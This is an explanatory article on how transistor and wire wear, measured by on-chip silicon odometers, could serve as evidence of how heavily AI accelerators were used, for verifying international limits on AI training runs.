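# Chip aging and on-chip odometers as evidence of past AI accelerator use

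## What an inspector would want to learn from a worn chip

Chip aging is the change in a circuit's electrical behavior that voltage, heat and switching cause over months and years. Transistors take longer to switch and metal wires can gain resistance, usually by amounts too small for a user to notice. A silicon odometer is a small on-chip circuit that measures this wear. Engineers devised such circuits to study how their products age, but the measurements might also let an outsider estimate how heavily someone has used a chip, without having to trust the owner's records.

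AI accelerators are chips, such as data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the training of the most powerful models, and many of these proposals would enforce the limits through the chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the organization's scientific advisers, gives the usual reasons: frontier training requires large amounts of computing power, and outsiders can detect the installations that supply it. Such an agreement needs some way to check what the chips in a known building have been doing. Wear measurement might provide one, but nobody appears to have published a test of it on an AI accelerator, so any claim about accelerators has to be inferred from test chips, microcontrollers and FPGAs (chips whose logic a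 user can reconfigure).

### A declaration and a suspicion

Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 accelerators ran at 30 percent utilization for six months, meaning that their arithmetic units were working 30 percent of the time. An inspector who examined the chips at the start returns at the end and suspects that the true figure was 90 percent.

Six months is about 4,380 hours. Each chip computed for about 1,310 of them by the operator's account and about 3,940 by the inspector's. Across the site, the two accounts differ by about 26 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). If a busy chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, an assumed round figure for something like Nvidia's H100, the disputed hours amount to about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,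 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The disputed hours would be enough for nearly forty runs of that size.

The inspector already knows where the site is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts, roughly the scale above which satellite images reliably reveal a data center. The inspector can find, count and handle the chips, but knows nothing for certain about the months between visits.

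### Four questions of rising difficulty

The easiest question to answer is whether a chip has been used at all, because a measurement only has to distinguish a worn chip from a fresh one. In the example, the answer is worthless because the operator admits to using the chips. It would matter if the operator had declared 2,000 of them to be unused spares, or if an agreement had required some of them to be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a control regime with such a requirement. If inspectors cannot establish what hardware is doing, the operator powers it down and the inspectors continuously verify that it stays off. Even a small amount of new wear on one of those chips would be hard to explain.

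The next quantity is the chip's power-on hours, the number of hours it was under voltage. Some kinds of wear need only a voltage on a transistor, so an idle chip ages too. Even an exact count of these hours would not settle the dispute, because operators commonly leave servers on. A chip that computed for 30 percent of the six months may have spent the same 4,380 hours under voltage as one that computed for 90 percent.

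The two parties disagree about how hard the chips computed. A busy chip switches more of its transistors and runs hotter than an idle one, and both speed up wear. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) attributes faster aging under heavy workloads to the larger area of active circuitry. So a chip at 90 percent should end the six months more worn than the same chip at 30 percent. It is much less clear whether the difference is large enough to measure, because heat and voltage also vary for reasons unrelated to workload. A lightly used accelerator in a hot corner of the hall might show similar wear to a heavily used one beside the cooling unit. Wear is still useful evidence because it accumulates separately in each chip. The operator's 30 percent is an average, which could come from 10,000 chips at 30 percent each or from 3,000 at full load and 7,000 idle. Readings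 from individual chips might distinguish these cases, while a power meter for the whole building would not.

The hardest question to answer from wear is whether the chips were training a model. Scher and colleagues treat distinguishing training from inference, the running of existing models, as the first task in monitoring chips. Efforts to recognize training from outside generally look at patterns in time. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, for example, analyzes the power signal of a single GPU in short windows. Wear is poor evidence of training because it is a running total that doesn't preserve these patterns. Six months of inference and six months of training, both at 90 percent utilization, use much the same arithmetic units, and nobody seems to have done the experiment needed to show that they leave different traces.

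The total can still provide indirect evidence about training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure called compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier checks the entries, for instance by re-running some of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run to have taken place. That argument depends on the total hours the chips worked, which the operator has a strong incentive to understate. If wear indicated about 13 million chip-hours and the registry covered them, no hours would be left for a hidden training run. If wear indicated about 39 million against the same registry, the operator would have to explain the other 26 million, and the inspector could demand that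 explanation without knowing what program had been running.

How sure the inspector must be before making that demand is partly a political question. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which each government based the number it proposed on how much uncertainty it would tolerate, not on seismology. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive verification. The running example is an easier case because its two accounts differ by a factor of three. Settling a dispute over 30 versus 40 percent would require a much more precise measurement.

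### How wear becomes a number

The transistors in ordinary digital chips work as switches. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, determines whether current can flow between two others, the source and the drain. An n-type transistor conducts when its gate voltage is high, and a p-type transistor conducts when its gate voltage is low. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct. For p-type transistors, engineers measure it downward from the supply voltage.

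One transistor of each kind makes an inverter, the simplest logic circuit. The p-type transistor connects the output to the supply, the n-type transistor connects it to ground, and the input is wired to both gates. A low input turns on the p-type transistor, which pulls the output high, and a high input turns on the n-type transistor, which pulls it low. Each change takes time because the output has to charge or drain the gates of the next circuit, and how long that takes depends on the transistor's current.

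A higher threshold slows the inverter because the current through a transistor that is switched on depends on the headroom, the amount by which the gate voltage exceeds the threshold. With a supply of 0.8 volts and a threshold of 0.30 volts, the headroom is 0.50 volts. If aging raises the threshold by 0.01 volts, the headroom shrinks by 2 percent. In the usual approximation, the current varies as the headroom raised to a power between 1 and 2, so it falls by 2 to 4 percent, and the inverter slows by about as much.

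A delay of a few trillionths of a second is hard to time directly. A ring oscillator turns it into something a simple counter can handle. It consists of an odd number of inverters in a closed loop. Because the number is odd, the loop can never settle: a high signal comes back round as a low one, flips everything again, and so on for as long as the power is on. One full cycle takes two trips around the ring, so for *N* inverters with an average delay *t* the frequency is

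*f* = 1 / (2*Nt*).

A ring of 101 inverters, each with a delay of 10 picoseconds, oscillates at about 495 million cycles per second, so a counter reaches about 495,000 in a thousandth of a second. If every inverter slows by 3 percent, the counter reaches only about 481,000 in the same time. This loss of 14,000 counts is easy to detect, and so is a much smaller one. Temperature and supply voltage also shift the frequency, so a silicon odometer usually compares a stressed ring with a protected one on the same chip.

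### A tool from reliability engineering

The silicon odometer was built for chip engineers rather than inspectors. John Keane and Chris Kim, who worked on it at the University of Minnesota, explain its purpose in IEEE Spectrum's *Transistor Aging*. Manufacturers know that their processors will slow down with age, so they set the rated clock speed low enough that almost every chip will still meet it at the end of its intended life. As a result, new chips run slower than they could. Engineers could study the slowdown by placing microscopic probes on single transistors, but the equipment can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the work was arduous and, for some effects, too slow. Keane and Kim put the measurement on the chip instead. They hoped that processors would one day track their own wear and adjust clock speed or voltage to suit. Their article ends with a joke that comes close to the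 inspector's problem, a classified ad in which the seller of an old laptop assures the buyer that its processor has hardly been used.

Chip buyers have a serious version of that worry, since dealers sometimes pull used components from discarded equipment and sell them as new. Researchers have applied aging measurements to this problem too, in methods such as *Silicon Dating* (2020), which looks for signs of wear in a chip's memory. The inspector in the example needs to know how much a chip has been used, while a buyer mostly needs to know whether it has been used at all.

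### Wear in the proposals for AI agreements

Since 2024, researchers have published several catalogs of ways to verify an agreement on AI. These catalogs draw on much the same evidence for checking the use of chips whose location is known.

Logs are the obvious place to start. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including data-center inspections in which inspectors read the chips' activity logs and look for signs of tampering. It also lists doctoring logs as a way to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but rates them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and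 colleagues, 2026) also assumes that current GPUs offer little telemetry an outsider can trust, and looks for other measurements that could indicate utilization.

Other methods monitor the chips with equipment attached from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, describes six layers of verification. One would use sensors, such as power meters, to check whether the declared work adds up to the expected total. Another would tap the network traffic between chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses such taps as its default source of evidence.

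Sensors have some experimental support. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's current for 23.4 hours with a coil outside the wire. He fitted a model only to permitted work (idling and inference) and had it flag whatever looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, both when the training was undisguised and when it was disguised in five different ways. Run as a continuous monitor, it also caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate each chip in the running example would set off about 500 false alarms in six months. The method provides evidence about training, where the evidence from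 wear is weakest, but the coil must be in place while the work is running.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, four rely on mechanisms inside the chip, and four rely on devices outside it. *Article VII*, a draft treaty text on the site of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, lists inspectors first among six ways to verify chip use, followed by cameras, physical measurements, on-chip mechanisms, operators' declarations and re-running declared work.

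None of these catalogs includes chip wear. Ansari's 20 hardware mechanisms omit it, as do the 28 that Scher (2026) compiled for restrictions on research in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, several of which concern chip use. A long appendix may mention aging in passing, but nobody seems to have proposed it as a method. The catalogs give no reason for the omission, and wear may not have been considered. The methods they prefer mostly observe chips as they run or depend on records made at the time. Wear would be of most interest when those methods had failed, for example because a sensor was down for a month or because the operator shut inspectors out for a season before letting them back in. Examining chips for wear would also fit easily into visits already proposed, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) has inspectors counting chips and checking them for tampering.

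No such agreement exists yet for wear evidence to support. Ansari says the international proposals are at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own proposal does not exist. The better-known verification methods are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until research advances substantially. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation if they adopted them today, though they think five years of serious effort would change that.

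## How transistors and wires wear out

Four processes cause most of the wear in a digital chip. Bias temperature instability (BTI) and hot-carrier degradation (HCD) gradually slow the transistors. Electromigration displaces metal in the wires, and oxide breakdown lets current leak through the insulation inside a transistor. Each process depends on a different mix of voltage, switching, current and heat. To tell 30 percent utilization from 90 percent, an inspector needs wear that depends on how much computing the chip has done, but BTI, the most prominent of the four, depends mainly on voltage.

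### Bias temperature instability

A thin insulating layer, the gate dielectric, separates a transistor's gate from the channel through which current flows. In a p-type transistor, the current consists of holes, which are missing electrons that behave like positive charges. Switching the transistor on draws holes up against the dielectric. The dielectric's atoms aren't arranged in a regular crystal, so it contains many defects, such as missing oxygen atoms. Occasionally a hole tunnels into the dielectric and a defect traps it. The trapped positive charge cancels part of the gate's effect on the channel, which raises the threshold voltage. Electrons can get trapped in n-type transistors in much the same way. According to Lanzieri, Martino and colleagues (2024) in *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems*, electron trapping became considerable when manufacturers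 switched to new dielectrics and metal gates.

A few charges are enough to cause the threshold shift in the earlier inverter example. Grasser, Rott and colleagues (2014), in *NBTI in Nanoscale MOSFETs*, put the average effect of one charge at about 1.8 millivolts in a transistor measuring 150 by 100 nanometers, so six would raise the threshold by about 0.01 volts.

Stress also creates new defects where the silicon meets the dielectric. Silicon atoms at that surface have spare bonds, which manufacturers fill with hydrogen. Prolonged stress breaks some of these silicon-hydrogen bonds and leaves sites that can hold charge. *Comphy v3.0* (Waldhoer, Schleich and colleagues, 2022) reports that most specialists now regard charge trapping in the dielectric as the dominant cause of BTI, with the new interface defects adding to it over longer times.

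Experiments by Grasser and colleagues contradict the reaction-diffusion model, which was the standard explanation for many years. In that model, stress frees hydrogen at the interface, and the rate at which the hydrogen drifts away controls both the wear and its later recovery. The researchers used transistors so small that each release of a trapped charge appeared as a separate step in the threshold voltage. They stressed a transistor for up to 1,000 seconds, let it recover for another 1,000, and repeated the cycle 100 times at each of nine stress durations. They ran about 20 of these experiments on four transistors, and each took about 12 days. If diffusion controlled recovery, the typical release time should have lengthened with the duration of the stress, and all the transistors should have recovered in the same way. Instead, each defect had its own release time, which changed with temperature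 but not with the duration of the stress. One transistor recovered strongly between 10 and 1,000 seconds after the stress ended, while another hardly recovered in that interval.

The dispute affects how an inspector could correct a reading for the time since the chip lost power. Under the diffusion model, one recovery curve would work for every transistor at every temperature, but measurements rule that out for single transistors. Averages are more regular. The mean of 27 small transistors followed the same course as one large transistor, and a ring oscillator also averages over many devices. Opinion on the theory hasn't completely settled. Lanzieri and colleagues still describe reaction-diffusion as the most prevalent model, while Guo, Huang and Chen (2026), in *RASP*, say the defect-based account is now widely accepted. The experiments on single defects seem hard to explain without it.

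### How slowly BTI grows

Whatever the microscopic cause, engineers describe the growth of BTI with a power law. In the form that Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, give for constant stress, it is

shift = *A* × *V*ᵐ × exp(−*E*ₐ/*kT*) × *t*ⁿ.

The shift is the rise in threshold voltage, *A* is a constant for the manufacturing process, *V* is the gate voltage and *t* is the time under stress. The exponent *m* measures how strongly wear depends on voltage. *T* is the absolute temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E*ₐ is the activation energy, which measures how strongly heat speeds up wear.

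The exponent *n* matters most to an inspector because it is so small. Babu and colleagues use 0.17, Grasser and colleagues measured about 1/6, and Lanzieri and colleagues give 1/4 as the usual value in the older model. With *n* = 0.2, doubling the stress time increases the shift by only about 15 percent, since 2^0.2 is about 1.15. Even if BTI built up only while a chip was computing, the chip that computed for 3,940 hours would have a shift just 25 percent larger than the chip that computed for 1,310.

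Much of the change also comes early. By the same formula, a new chip reaches 35 percent of its six-month shift after one day and 70 percent after one month. A chip that has spent two years under stress adds less than 5 percent to its total shift over the next six months.

Voltage and temperature can easily hide differences of this size. Assuming *m* is 3, a 5 percent higher supply voltage would increase the shift by 16 percent, slightly more than the increase from doubling the time. Assuming an activation energy of 0.1 electronvolts, a chip at 80 °C would have a 22 percent larger shift than one at 60 °C, which is nearly as large as the 25 percent difference between the operator's account and the inspector's.

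### Why an idle chip ages

BTI needs a voltage on the gate but no current through the channel. In an inverter with a steady input, one of the two transistors is always on, and it keeps aging until the input changes. A powered but idle accelerator contains an enormous number of logic gates in this state. Karimi, Danger and colleagues say in *Predictive Aging of Reliability of two Delay PUFs* that BTI in p-type transistors continues whenever the circuit has power, while hot-carrier damage occurs only when the circuit is active.

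Some transistors age more when a circuit is idle than when it is working, because a transistor that switches on and off recovers a little during each off period. Babu and colleagues account for this recovery by multiplying the shift by the fraction of time the transistor is on, raised to the power 0.35. By that rule, a transistor that is on half the time has 78 percent of the shift of one that is on continuously. A busy circuit could therefore show less BTI than an idle one at the same voltage and temperature, if the idle one happened to stop with the wrong transistors on.

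Other circuits wear more the more they are used, as an inspector would hope. In *Device Aging*, Kraak, Taouil and colleagues simulated BTI in a one-kilobyte memory, using a model of a 14-nanometer process. After three simulated years at 85 °C, the delay of the address decoder, which selects a row of the memory, had grown by about 6.9 percent when the memory was idle 80 percent of the time and by about 9.2 percent when it was idle 20 percent of the time. Four times the activity thus produced a third more wear, roughly what the power law gives for four times the stress time.

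The simulation held temperature and supply voltage fixed, so the difference came from how long the transistors spent switched on. In a real accelerator, computing would also heat the chip. Accelerators may also lower the supply voltage when idle or disconnect some blocks from power, and a disconnected block stops aging and begins to recover. BTI is a fair indicator of time under voltage, but how it relates to utilization depends on the circuit and on how the chip behaves when idle.

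### Recovery

Once the gate voltage goes away, defects start to release the charges they hold. Grasser and colleagues describe each defect by two average times, one for capturing a charge (*τ*c) and one for releasing it (*τ*e). After a stress of duration *t*s and a recovery of duration *t*r, the probability that the defect still holds a charge is

*P* = (1 − exp(−*t*s/*τ*c)) × exp(−*t*r/*τ*e).

A defect that takes about an hour to capture a charge and about a day to release it will almost certainly hold one after months of stress. The chance that it still holds the charge is 96 percent an hour after the power goes off and about one in a thousand after a week. A transistor's threshold shift is the sum of the contributions of all its defects, whose release times range from microseconds to longer than any experiment has lasted.

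Because the release times cover so many orders of magnitude, the average recovery is roughly logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in waiting time removing about the same amount of wear. The few tens of microseconds that IEEE Spectrum gives for BTI recovery can only cover the fast part. Grasser and colleagues took their first readings on small transistors after 100 microseconds and still saw recovery up to the end of the experiment at 1,000 seconds. If the logarithmic pattern continued beyond that, a chip would lose about as much wear between one hour and one week without power as between one second and three minutes. An inspector would have to know when the chip last had power, though an error of a few hours would matter little after a week.

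Heat makes defects release trapped charge faster. One of the transistors recovered strongly between 10 and 1,000 seconds after stress at 125 °C. When stressed at 200 °C, it barely recovered after the first second, because the same defects had emptied much sooner. An operator could therefore bake chips to speed up their recovery.

The permanent share of the shift is uncertain. Lanzieri and colleagues cite some evidence that recovery can be complete and other studies in which part of the shift lasts. Grasser and colleagues cautiously suggest defining the permanent part as whatever takes longer to disappear than the experiment lasted. Their experiment lasted 1,000 seconds, but an inspector is interested in what remains after months. Most of what remains after such a wait probably comes from interface defects and the slowest traps in the dielectric.

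### Hot-carrier degradation

Charge carriers gain energy from the voltage between source and drain as they cross the channel. They lose most of it in collisions, but a few reach the drain end with far more energy than average. These hot carriers can enter the dielectric or break silicon-hydrogen bonds at its edge. Either kind of damage raises the threshold voltage, as BTI does.

Breaking a bond this way is difficult. In *Understanding Hot Carrier Reliability in FinFET Technology from Trap-based Approach*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) simulated three extra electrons striking a silicon-hydrogen bond. The bond gained 0.018 electronvolts, but breaking it takes at least 2.8. If a neighboring oxygen-hydrogen group holds its hydrogen atom close to the bond's, the two atoms can leave as a molecule, which lowers the barrier to 1.17 electronvolts. This suggests that damage begins at unusual spots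 in the interface.

HCD depends on switching because it requires a current through the channel and a substantial voltage along it simultaneously. Once an inverter's output has settled, the transistor that is on has almost no voltage between its source and drain, and the one that is off carries almost no current. A transistor has plenty of both only during a transition, so Lanzieri and colleagues treat the damage as proportional to the switching frequency. HCD therefore gives an inspector more direct evidence of past use than BTI does, although some circuits, such as the clock wiring, may keep switching while an accelerator waits for work.

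Babu and colleagues give a formula that has the same general shape as the one for BTI:

shift = *C* × *F* × exp(−*E*ₐ/*kT*) × *t*ⁿ.

*C* is a process constant, *F* combines the effects of channel length, gate voltage and the electric fields in the transistor, and *t* is the time under stress. The exponent *n* typically lies between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.5, doubling the time raises the shift by 41 percent, compared with 15 percent for BTI. The two accounts of the accelerators' use differ by a factor of three in switching time, which at the same exponent makes the shift 73 percent larger under the account with more switching. Across the typical range of exponents, the difference is 39 to 116 percent.

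One plausible reason for HCD's larger exponent is that BTI largely fills existing defects, starting with those that capture a charge fastest, while HCD mostly creates new defects and has many unbroken bonds left to break. A single exponent is only an approximation. In the model of Wang and colleagues, damage at the interface follows a power law that eventually levels off, while damage inside the dielectric grows with the logarithm of time. They found that different models fitted short experiments equally well but diverged widely over long periods. An exponent measured over a few days in a laboratory may therefore be wrong for six months in a data center.

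Heat can either reduce or increase the damage that carriers do. Carriers in a hotter crystal collide more often and lose energy before they do damage, but heat also helps bonds break. Wang and colleagues found that, in n-type transistors under one range of voltages, warming reduced the damage at lower temperatures (a negative activation energy) and increased it at higher ones (a positive activation energy).

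HCD recovers much less than BTI when the stress ends. A trapped charge can escape, but a broken bond is repaired only if a hydrogen atom returns, which seldom happens at room temperature. Lanzieri and colleagues say HCD has no recovery phase, and Wang and colleagues call its defects hardly recoverable. HCD is therefore the better record of past use for an inspector who arrives months later, but it is hard to separate from BTI because both slow an ordinary ring oscillator.

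### Electromigration

Electrons flowing through a wire collide with its metal atoms and push some of them along. The wire loses atoms at the end where the electrons enter and gains them at the other end, so the metal is stretched at one end and squeezed at the other. Sapatnekar (2026), in *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems*, describes how this mechanical stress, *σ*, develops along the wire:

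∂*σ*/∂*t* = ∂/∂*x* [*κ* (∂*σ*/∂*x* + *G*)].

*G* is the push of the electrons and is proportional to the current density (the current per unit of cross-sectional area). The term ∂*σ*/∂*x* is the opposing push from the crowded end of the wire. Their sum determines the net flow of atoms, and *κ*, which rises steeply with temperature, determines how fast the stress changes. In a short wire, the opposing push can grow until it balances the push of the electrons and the atoms stop moving. If the stress is then too small to tear the metal, the wire never fails from electromigration. This happens when the product of current density and length is below a critical value, the Blech limit.

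In longer wires the stress may exceed what the metal can bear, and a cavity called a void opens. Until then, the wire's resistance hardly changes, so an inspector who measured it would find little sign of wear even if the wire had used up most of its life. Copper wires have a thin lining that still conducts around a small void, so the resistance rises moderately at first and then more and more as the void grows. Engineers commonly count a wire as failed when its resistance rises by 10 percent.

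Chip designers estimate that life with Black's equation:

*t*₅₀ = (*A*/*j*ⁿ) × exp(*E*ₐ/*kT*).

Here *t*₅₀ is the typical time to failure, *A* is a constant for the wire and *j* is the current density. The exponent *n* is between 1 and 2 for copper, so doubling the current cuts the lifetime to between a half and a quarter. Babu and colleagues put the activation energy for copper at 0.8 to 1.2 electronvolts. At 1.0 electronvolts, warming a wire from 60 to 80 °C shortens its life by a factor of about seven. The equation gives a time to failure rather than a shift that grows gradually. Engineers calibrate it by running test wires hot and at high currents, so that they fail within hours.

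Wear depends on the direction of the current as well as its size. In the wires that deliver power to the transistors, current nearly always flows the same way, so the displacement accumulates. Signal wires carry current one way to charge the next gate and the other way to drain it, so each pulse undoes part of the displacement from the previous one. Sapatnekar expresses the net effect at one end of a wire as *J*₊ − *rJ*₋, where *J*₊ and *J*₋ are the average current densities in the two directions and *r* is the share of the damage that reverse current undoes. With equal currents and an assumed *r* of 0.9, a signal wire wears like a supply wire carrying a tenth of the current. If *n* is 2, the signal wire lasts a hundred times as long as a supply wire carrying the full current. The cancellation is never perfect, partly because p-type and n-type transistors don't deliver exactly the same current.

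Supply wires look useful to an inspector because their wear distinguishes computing from idling better than any other kind of wear does. An accelerator draws much more current when it computes. Suppose an idle chip draws a fifth of the full current. With *n* = 2, and assuming that damage adds up, an idle hour would use up only 1/25 as much of the wire's life as a busy hour, or less if the idle chip was cooler.

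Almost none of this can be detected early enough to be useful. Sapatnekar takes ten years as a typical lifetime for computing products, so most supply wires should have no void after six months. The supply network also has many parallel paths, so a chip can keep working normally after one fails. If the current stops before a void opens, *G* becomes zero in the stress equation and the stress slowly evens out, so some of the accumulated effect may disappear without ever changing the resistance.

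### Oxide breakdown

A voltage across the gate dielectric also creates new defects inside it, and more of them at high temperatures. At first the defects are too far apart to conduct, but eventually a few happen to line up and form a path that leaks a small current from the gate to the channel. The leak heats its surroundings and creates more defects, and the path may eventually become a short circuit that destroys the transistor. This damage is irreversible. Like BTI, it depends on time under voltage, but when it starts in any one transistor is largely a matter of chance. A single breakdown is therefore very weak evidence of hours of use, and an inspector would need to count failures among many transistors.

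### FinFETs and nanosheets

Much of the evidence on wear comes from older, flat transistors, such as those Grasser and colleagues measured, which were made with a 120-nanometer process. The H100 and similar accelerators use FinFETs, in which the channel is an upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. The newest manufacturing processes replace the fin with a stack of nanosheets, thin strips of silicon that the gate surrounds completely.

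Transistors with these shapes age through the same mechanisms as flat ones. Guo and colleagues describe defects in the dielectric as a problem common to flat transistors, FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors (which include nanosheets). The formulas also keep their general form, and Babu and colleagues report that other researchers validated a detailed BTI model on several kinds of FinFET. But the constants change, and so does how much each mechanism contributes to aging.

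Heat is one cause. A fin has few paths for heat to escape, so its channel can become hotter than the chip around it, and Lanzieri and colleagues expect this self-heating to get worse as these structures become taller and narrower. Self-heating may matter less in accelerators than in laboratory tests. Wang and colleagues found that transistors switching a million times a second heated up almost as much as transistors under constant stress, but that the effect was negligible at a billion times a second. Accelerators run at more than a billion cycles a second, so if this result carries over to them, the chip's overall temperature should matter more than the heating of individual transistors.

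Another change weakens the link between HCD and switching. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and in very short channels the leaking carriers can gain enough energy to do damage. Wang and colleagues compared 7-nanometer FinFETs with 16/14-nanometer ones and found that this off-state wear became more severe as transistors shrank. In a modern accelerator, some of what looks like hot-carrier damage from switching may therefore have accumulated while the chip was idle.

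Waldhoer and colleagues cite a simulation of ten years of BTI in FinFET and nanosheet ring oscillators. Chip manufacturers have the measurements needed to set the constants in such simulations. Engineers interviewed by Semiconductor Engineering consider the manufacturers' aging models well calibrated against real silicon, but expect 3 and 2 nanometer processes to need new modeling work. An inspector would probably have to get the constants from the manufacturer or measure them on sample chips.

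### Uneven wear across a chip

Parts of a chip age at different rates, so no single number describes the wear of the whole chip. Marc Swinnen of the software company Ansys told Semiconductor Engineering that circuits age more the more they switch, so a block in constant use can age much faster than a rarely used neighbor. Design methods nevertheless tend to treat the entire chip as aging equally. Local heat adds to the differences because a busy block warms itself and the area next to it.

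Kraak and colleagues found that even the parts of a single tiny memory aged by very different amounts. Under the workload that aged each part most, delay grew by 9.2 percent in the address decoder, 6.4 percent in the memory cells and 5.6 percent in the timing circuit. The timing circuit aged least but contributed most to the slowdown of the whole memory, because the longest signal paths ran through it. Measuring only the memory's total speed would therefore have been misleading about how much each part had aged.

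The same unevenness might help an inspector of accelerators. The arithmetic units do most of their switching when the chip computes, while some control circuits run whenever the chip has power. If both were at similar temperatures, the difference in their wear would be a better measure of utilization than either reading alone, because time under voltage and the temperature of the data hall would affect both. This is an inference from how the mechanisms work. In practice, though, the arithmetic units would run hotter than the rest of the chip when busy.

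The mechanisms compare as follows, with "fading" meaning what disappears after the stress ends at ordinary temperatures.

| Mechanism | Power-on hours | Switching | Current | Heat | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI | Yes, in every transistor that is on | Indirectly, through the share of time each transistor is on | No | Yes; heat also speeds recovery | A large part, starting within microseconds; the lasting share is disputed |
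| HCD | Slightly, through leakage in transistors that are off | Yes, this is the main driver | Yes, in the channel during transitions | Yes, but in some conditions heat reduces it | Very little |
| Electromigration in supply wires | Weakly, through the idle current | Indirectly, because switching draws current | Yes, and it accumulates | Very strongly | Some stress before a void opens; little afterwards |
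| Electromigration in signal wires | No | Yes, but weakly | Mostly cancels as the current reverses | Very strongly | Reverse current undoes much of it during use |
| Oxide breakdown | Yes, but only as a matter of chance | Little | No, until a leak forms | Yes | None |

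## How a silicon odometer measures wear

A silicon odometer compares a stressed ring oscillator with a protected one on the same chip. Kim, Persaud and Kim of the University of Minnesota introduced the circuit in *Silicon odometer* (2007) and published a longer account in 2008. They built it on a test chip made with a 130-nanometer process.

### The beat between two rings

The two rings have the same design. The stressed ring stays under voltage while the chip is in use, so it wears. The protected ring stays off except during readings and hardly ages. To take a reading, the odometer briefly runs both rings at once.

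Suppose the protected ring completes 500 million cycles a second and the stressed ring 495 million, a gap of 1 percent. If they start in step, the stressed ring falls behind by a hundredth of a cycle with each cycle of the protected ring. After 100 of those cycles, it is a whole cycle behind and the two are in step again. Two guitar strings slightly out of tune produce the same effect, a slow pulsing called a beat.

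A flip-flop, a small circuit that stores whether its input is high or low at a given instant, detects the beat. One ring supplies the input and the other determines when the flip-flop samples it. The flip-flop's output rises and falls at the difference between the two frequencies, here 5 million times a second. A counter then records how many cycles the protected ring completes during one beat:

*N* = *f*p / (*f*p − *f*s) = 1/*g*.

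Here *f*p and *f*s are the frequencies of the protected and stressed rings, and *g* is the gap as a fraction of *f*p. With a gap of 1 percent, *N* is 100. If the stressed ring then slows by another 0.01 percent, the gap becomes 1.01 percent and *N* falls to 99. These example figures come from Satapathy's 2014 thesis at the same university, *A Revolving Reference Odometer Circuit for BTI-Induced Frequency Fluctuation Measurements*.

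A plain counter must count 10,000 cycles before a slowdown of 0.01 percent changes its total by one, while the beat method needs about 100. Kim, Persaud and Kim claimed that the method resolved delays 50 times more finely than earlier techniques. That is plausible because, over the same measuring time, its advantage over a plain counter equals *N*, which is 50 when the gap is 2 percent.

The sensitivity depends on the gap, which grows as the ring wears:

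| Gap between the rings | Count | Further slowing that lowers the count by one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 0.0025% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 2% | 50 | 0.04% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.26% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.1% |

An odometer is therefore most precise on a nearly new chip. On a heavily worn one, counting over many beats can restore precision but takes longer. Satapathy's circuit also couldn't measure a gap below about 0.4 percent between the rings' speeds, because the count would have exceeded 255, the largest number its eight bits could hold. If the stressed ring started out faster than the protected one, wear would first close the gap and then open it again, so one count could stand for two different amounts of wear. Manufacturing differences give every pair of rings its own starting gap, so an inspector would need a baseline reading for each chip, taken at the factory or on an earlier visit.

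### What the comparison cancels

Suppose the chip is warmer at the second visit, so both rings run 3 percent slower. Their frequencies are 485 million and 480.15 million. The gap is still 1 percent, so the count is still 100. Anything that slows both rings in the same proportion, including most changes in temperature and supply voltage, does not affect the count.

A difference between the rings can change the count even without wear. If the stressed ring runs 0.1 percent slower only because it sits closer to a hot part of the chip, the count falls from 100 to 91, which looks like wear. Designers therefore put the two rings side by side.

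Voltage also changes how strongly a given amount of wear shows up. Satapathy relates the fractional slowdown to the rise in threshold voltage, Δ*V*t, by

Δ*f*/*f* = Δ*V*t / (*V*dd − *V*t),

where *V*dd is the supply voltage and *V*t the threshold. The denominator is the headroom. With a threshold of 0.4 volts, a rise of 4 millivolts slows the ring by 0.4 percent at 1.4 volts and by 1 percent at 0.8 volts. Satapathy saw this on the test chip, where the measured slowdown jumped as soon as the supply dropped, before the transistors had time to recover. An inspector should use the same voltage at every visit, and a low voltage would make the wear easier to see.

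The comparison corrects only for conditions during the reading. A ring that spent six months at 80 °C is more worn than one that spent six months at 60 °C, and the protected ring holds no record of those temperatures because it was off the whole time. In Satapathy's measurements, the slowdown at 80 °C was about twice that at 25 °C. (The BTI formula gives a factor of 1.8 with the activation energy of 0.1 electronvolts assumed earlier.) Even with a perfect odometer reading, an inspector can't tell a long cool period of use from a shorter hot one.

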